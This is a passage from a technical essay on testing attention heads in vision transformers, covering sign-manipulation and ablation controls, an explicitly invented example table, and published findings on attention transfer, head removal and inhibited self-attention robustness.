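
### Changing the signs

The simplest test of whether the signs matter is to set all negative attention weights to zero. The network is not retrained, unlike Zexer and Azencot's time-series model, so it cannot adjust, and the result shows whether this particular network relies on those weights.

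Every head has an equivalent that behaves identically but has opposite attention weights, so clipping the negative weights would remove different tokens in each. The test should therefore clip the negative weights in one run and the positive weights in another. A head needs both signs only if both runs do clear damage. Clipping also weakens the head, so each run needs a control that deletes randomly chosen weights with the same total squared weight.

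Replacing the weights with their absolute values tests whether their relative signs matter, while keeping the size of every weight. This test also has two versions, |a_ij| and −|a_ij|. In a head whose weights are all negative, the first would reverse the output and the second would leave it unchanged. Saratchandran and colleagues remark that the sign is not critical. If that applies to the output as well as to where attention falls, one of the two versions should preserve most of the head's effect.

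If randomly reversing the signs of the weights damages a head's output, this shows that the signs have to be consistent, not that the head subtracts anything. Suppose all 196 weights in a row are +0.05 and all the value vectors equal m. The head's output is 9.8m. After random sign changes, its typical length is only √196 × 0.05 = 0.7 times that of m, so the change would ruin a head that had no negative weights. If a head still works when its weights are replaced by their absolute values but fails with random signs, it needs consistent signs and little else.

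### Controls for the wrong kind of success or failure

Removing the whole head provides the baseline. This requires setting the head's 64 numbers to zero before the layer's output matrix mixes all the heads. Huang found existing code that mistakenly zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the two methods identified completely different heads as the five most important.

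We can check whether a result depends on the proposed pattern by repeating the test with a random one. For the same-row test, we can move each query's 14 same-row weights to 14 random keys, which preserves the norm and the row sum. For vertical lines, we can shuffle the column means among the keys, using the same order for every query. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. The study replaced attention scores in selected layers of models that answer questions about images, using maps from the image encoder, a measure of how complex each patch was, and random noise. None of these replacements reduced performance, and some improved it. Without the random noise test, the first two results would have looked like evidence for those patterns.

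It is useful to compare a head with the others in its layer, especially because people tend to pick a head for its striking map. If the same-row test preserves 90% of the effect of most heads in layer 2, passing it is little evidence about head 8 in particular. Huang made a similar comparison between five selected heads and random sets from the same layers. On new examples, removing the selected heads one at a time reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random sets. The effect was real, but the evidence that it was specific to copying was weak, and became weaker in a larger run.

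These tests are needed even when an attention pattern is sharp. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, two first-layer heads concentrated their attention to the same degree, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

Redundancy can hide a head's role, since an early head could be important in normal operation even if later layers make up for its loss. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found similar compensation in models that rotate queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. When they switched off the rotations in the first six layers and kept them in the last six, the models recovered 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure by the twelfth layer.

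If removing a head barely changes the loss, the share of the head's effect that remains after an edit is a ratio of two very small numbers and is uninformative. One can instead measure the change in the layer's own output, before later layers compensate, or edit several similar heads together. Neither test alone shows that the head matters to the prediction.

An edit can also do damage by producing outputs of an unfamiliar size. In the earlier example of a head that compares the two sides of an image row, seven weights are +0.05 and seven are −0.05. Their sum is 0, so anything that all the value vectors share cancels out. Taking absolute values raises the sum to 0.7, and the shared part then reaches later layers, which have never received it from this head. The loss might rise for that reason rather than because the comparison is gone. Rescaling each token's edited output to its original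 length limits the problem, although the direction may still be unusual.

Huang raises the same concern about setting a head's output to zero. A useful second baseline is to replace the output with the head's average output, or with its output on another image. Zero may be less unusual for cubic attention than for softmax, because a cubic head can produce an output near zero when all its scores are small. Measuring the lengths of the head's outputs on ordinary images would show whether this happens.

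### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone tests layer 2, head 8 of a cubic ViT-B on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with a passing mark of 80%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Change to the head | Loss | Share of the head's effect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 100% |
| Head removed | 0.940 | 0% |
| Only same-row weights kept | 0.904 | 90% |
| Only same-column weights kept | 0.936 | 10% |
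| Same-row weights moved to random keys | 0.942 | −5% |
| Average weight for each displacement | 0.924 | 40% |
| Absolute values | 0.932 | 20% |
| Absolute values with a minus sign | 0.950 | −25% |

If the change in loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 50,000 images has an uncertainty of about 0.0009. The shares are then accurate to within a few percentage points, which is enough to distinguish most of these results.

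The same-row reading passes the test. The same-column weights failed, which rules out the main alternative. Their failure also rules out an explanation based on patches attending to themselves, since both runs kept those weights. The random keys show that the positions of the weights matter.

A fixed pattern of displacements preserves only 40% of the effect, so the head's weights don't depend on displacement alone. The head may respond to particular content within each row. The relative signs also matter, because neither run with absolute values comes close to 80%. Before concluding that the head compares patches, one would repeat both of these runs with the output rescaled to its original length.

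If removing the head had raised the loss only to 0.901, an increase of about one standard error, every share in the table would be mostly noise.

No published test of this kind appears to exist for the two cubic heads. Saratchandran and colleagues compare heat maps and the accuracy of complete models, but report no experiment that changes the weights in either head. The readings of these heads remain hypotheses. Anyone with the trained model could run most of these tests in an afternoon, since none requires retraining.

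### What interventions in vision transformers have found

Some experiments have changed attention maps in softmax vision transformers or copied them from one model to another. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, asked how much of the benefit of pretraining lies in the attention maps. The pretrained model, or teacher, was a ViT-Large that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. In one experiment, a new model copied the teacher's attention map for each image and learned everything else from scratch. In another, the new model computed its own maps but was also trained to match the teacher's.

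| Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Copied attention maps | 85.1% |
| Attention maps trained to match the teacher's | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7% |

The maps alone therefore provided most or all of the benefit. Copying only the last 15 of the 24 layers, or only 12 of the 16 heads in each layer, worked almost as well as copying every map. This is good evidence that attention patterns matter, but it doesn't support any particular reading of them, because the new model received 384 maps for every image, including any details a human reader would overlook.

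The result is also less general than it first seemed. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Transfer helped with seven families and hurt with four, including CLIP and DINOv2. In the worst case, accuracy was 5.1 points lower than with training from scratch.

Qin and colleagues traced the failures to differences in architecture. The four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as learned factors that rescale each layer's output. When the researchers added these components to the student, randomly initialized, transfer helped in all four families. The components lowered accuracy when the student trained without a teacher, so the components alone do not explain the gain.

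Map quality didn't predict success either. Qin and colleagues measured how well each teacher's final attention maps located the object in a photograph. DINOv2 scored 69.8% and failed as a teacher, while DeiT scored 51.6% and succeeded. An attention map's usefulness evidently depends on the network around it, which is a reason to test a cubic head inside its own model. Transfer from a cubic model to a softmax one would also need a different method, because softmax can't reproduce negative weights and the usual training objective requires each row to be a probability distribution.

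Other studies have removed single heads. Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, trained a ViT to locate chirps (sounds whose pitch rises or falls) in spectrograms. The images also contained irrelevant items such as titles and axis labels. Removing one head raised the error by an average of 0.11% in the first three layers and 0.34% in layer 6. Several heads in layers 4 and 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp.

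These effects are small, and Bahador acknowledges that other heads may compensate for the loss of an early one. The averages by layer also don't show whether the heads with chirp-shaped maps mattered more than their neighbours, which would require comparing the two groups within each layer. For the cubic model, the result suggests that removing a head from layer 2 may change the loss too little for the other tests to be informative.

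Removing a head can also improve a model. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, distinguishes expert heads, which focus on regions relevant to the task, from interfering heads, which often attend to the background. The study removed interfering heads from a ViT-B/16 and tested it on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some water birds appear on land and some land birds appear on water.

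| Heads removed | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Random heads, five trials | 49.9% ± 2.5 | 76.2% ± 1.3 |
| Interfering heads | 60.1% | 83.3% |

The comparison with random heads makes this result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. The improvement on the worst group is about four standard deviations larger than expected from random removal. This shows that the removed heads harmed performance on Waterbirds, but because the intervention removed their whole output, the harm could have come from their value vectors rather than their attention weights. *CIGMA*, another method from CVPR 2026, starts from the objection that pruning heads to raise accuracy doesn't show whether the model now relies on the object.

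Mannes and colleagues came closer to testing a spatial reading. They studied four ViT-B models that add position embeddings at the input. To analyze the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each token into a small number of active features. About 20 of 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns of patches. Deleting the row features made a patch's row much harder to recover from its token but barely affected recovery of its column, and deleting the column features did the reverse. Moving the positional features between patches, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points.

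Deleting random features had little effect on the spatial structure, even when they were as active as the positional ones. The same method could test where the cubic head's bands come from. If the head matches patches by row, deleting the row features before layer 2 should make the bands fade, while deleting the column features should not. Replacing the weights, by contrast, tests how the bands affect the prediction.

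### Why a head needs testing on varied images

A head can behave as expected in every test on one set of inputs and do something else on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining heads in language models across a broad range of text. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using the tool, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words.

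The examples suggested that the head responded to all the years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Another head, known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, more generally repeats relevant information from earlier in the text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

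Constructed inputs helped explain a third head, whose attention to places and people looked confusing in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The researchers still think this is only part of what the head does, because many of its examples from ordinary text don't fit.

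The cubic heat maps are averages over 128 training images, which can include at most 128 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers should also test a reading of these maps on the validation set, on drawings and close-ups, and on rotated or shifted photographs. They should report the results for each group separately, because a head that attends within rows only in landscapes could still appear to do so on average.

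A head's effect on the output can also change between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, one checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other checking for proper nesting. Models with heads that tracked nesting usually applied the nesting rule to new strings on which the two rules gave different answers.

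Removing those heads showed, surprisingly, that some of them had been suppressing the nesting rule. How much removing a head affected the model on the training type of string was also only weakly correlated with how much it affected the model on the new type. The pattern was therefore a good predictor of what the model would do, but a poor guide to what the head contributed. A reading of a cubic head that fails a replacement test can still be useful for prediction, as long as nobody presents it as an account of the head's effect.

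### Sharper maps and changes in behaviour

Changing a whole model's attention mechanism allows a broader comparison between its attention maps and its behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues did this with their Inhibited Self-Attention (ISA), which subtracts a softmin map from a softmax map. ISA's final weights are never negative, so it uses low scores to sharpen attention but doesn't subtract value vectors.

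They trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, with ISA and compared it with a softmax version and a differential version, which allows negative weights. They used relevance maps for about 12,500 images to measure object focus at a range of thresholds. At high thresholds, which keep only the strongest attention, ISA's object focus was more than 25 percentage points above the softmax model's. The differential model levelled off at around 71%, about 5 points below ISA.

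If the models with sharper maps also relied less on the background, they should classify misleading images more accurately. One test adds a watermark of Chinese characters to ImageNet photographs. Another, ImageNet-R, uses drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Change with watermark (points) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
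|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.9 ± 0.1 | −10.0 ± 0.8 | 39.4 ± 0.1 |
| Differential | 79.1 ± 0.0 | −10.0 ± 1.5 | 39.2 ± 0.1 |
| ISA | 79.0 ± 0.1 | −9.3 ± 0.4 | 40.4 ± 0.1 |

ISA reduced the drop caused by the watermark by 0.7 points, but the error ranges overlap. The watermark also makes models more likely to recognise cartons, apparently because it resembles the printing on them. This effect was 28.7 points for the softmax model, 27.0 for ISA and 31.3 for the differential model, again with wide error ranges. The improvement on ImageNet-R is clearer, at 1.0 point. On Waterbirds, ISA raised accuracy on the worst group from 81.6% to 83.8%, and differential attention raised it to 82.9%.

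ISA may well make a model slightly more robust, but a reader who saw only the maps would expect a much larger change. This mismatch is even clearer in the differential model. Its maps focused more on objects than the softmax model's, but it lost just as much accuracy to the watermark and did no better on ImageNet-R.

In object detection, by contrast, less focused attention did not go with a larger loss of precision. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much of each detector's attention fell on the objects, then moved the objects onto unusual backgrounds such as volcanoes and glaciers. The softmax detector placed 42.5% of its attention on the objects, and its precision fell from 38.2 to 37.5 on the new backgrounds. The differential detector placed only 39.4% there, but its precision stayed at 37.7. ISA had the most focused attention, at 44.6%, and its precision stayed at 38.6. They attribute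 the differential detector's stability to its lower overall performance, not to robustness. Its attention maps would have suggested that it depended most on the background, but changing the background did not reduce its precision.
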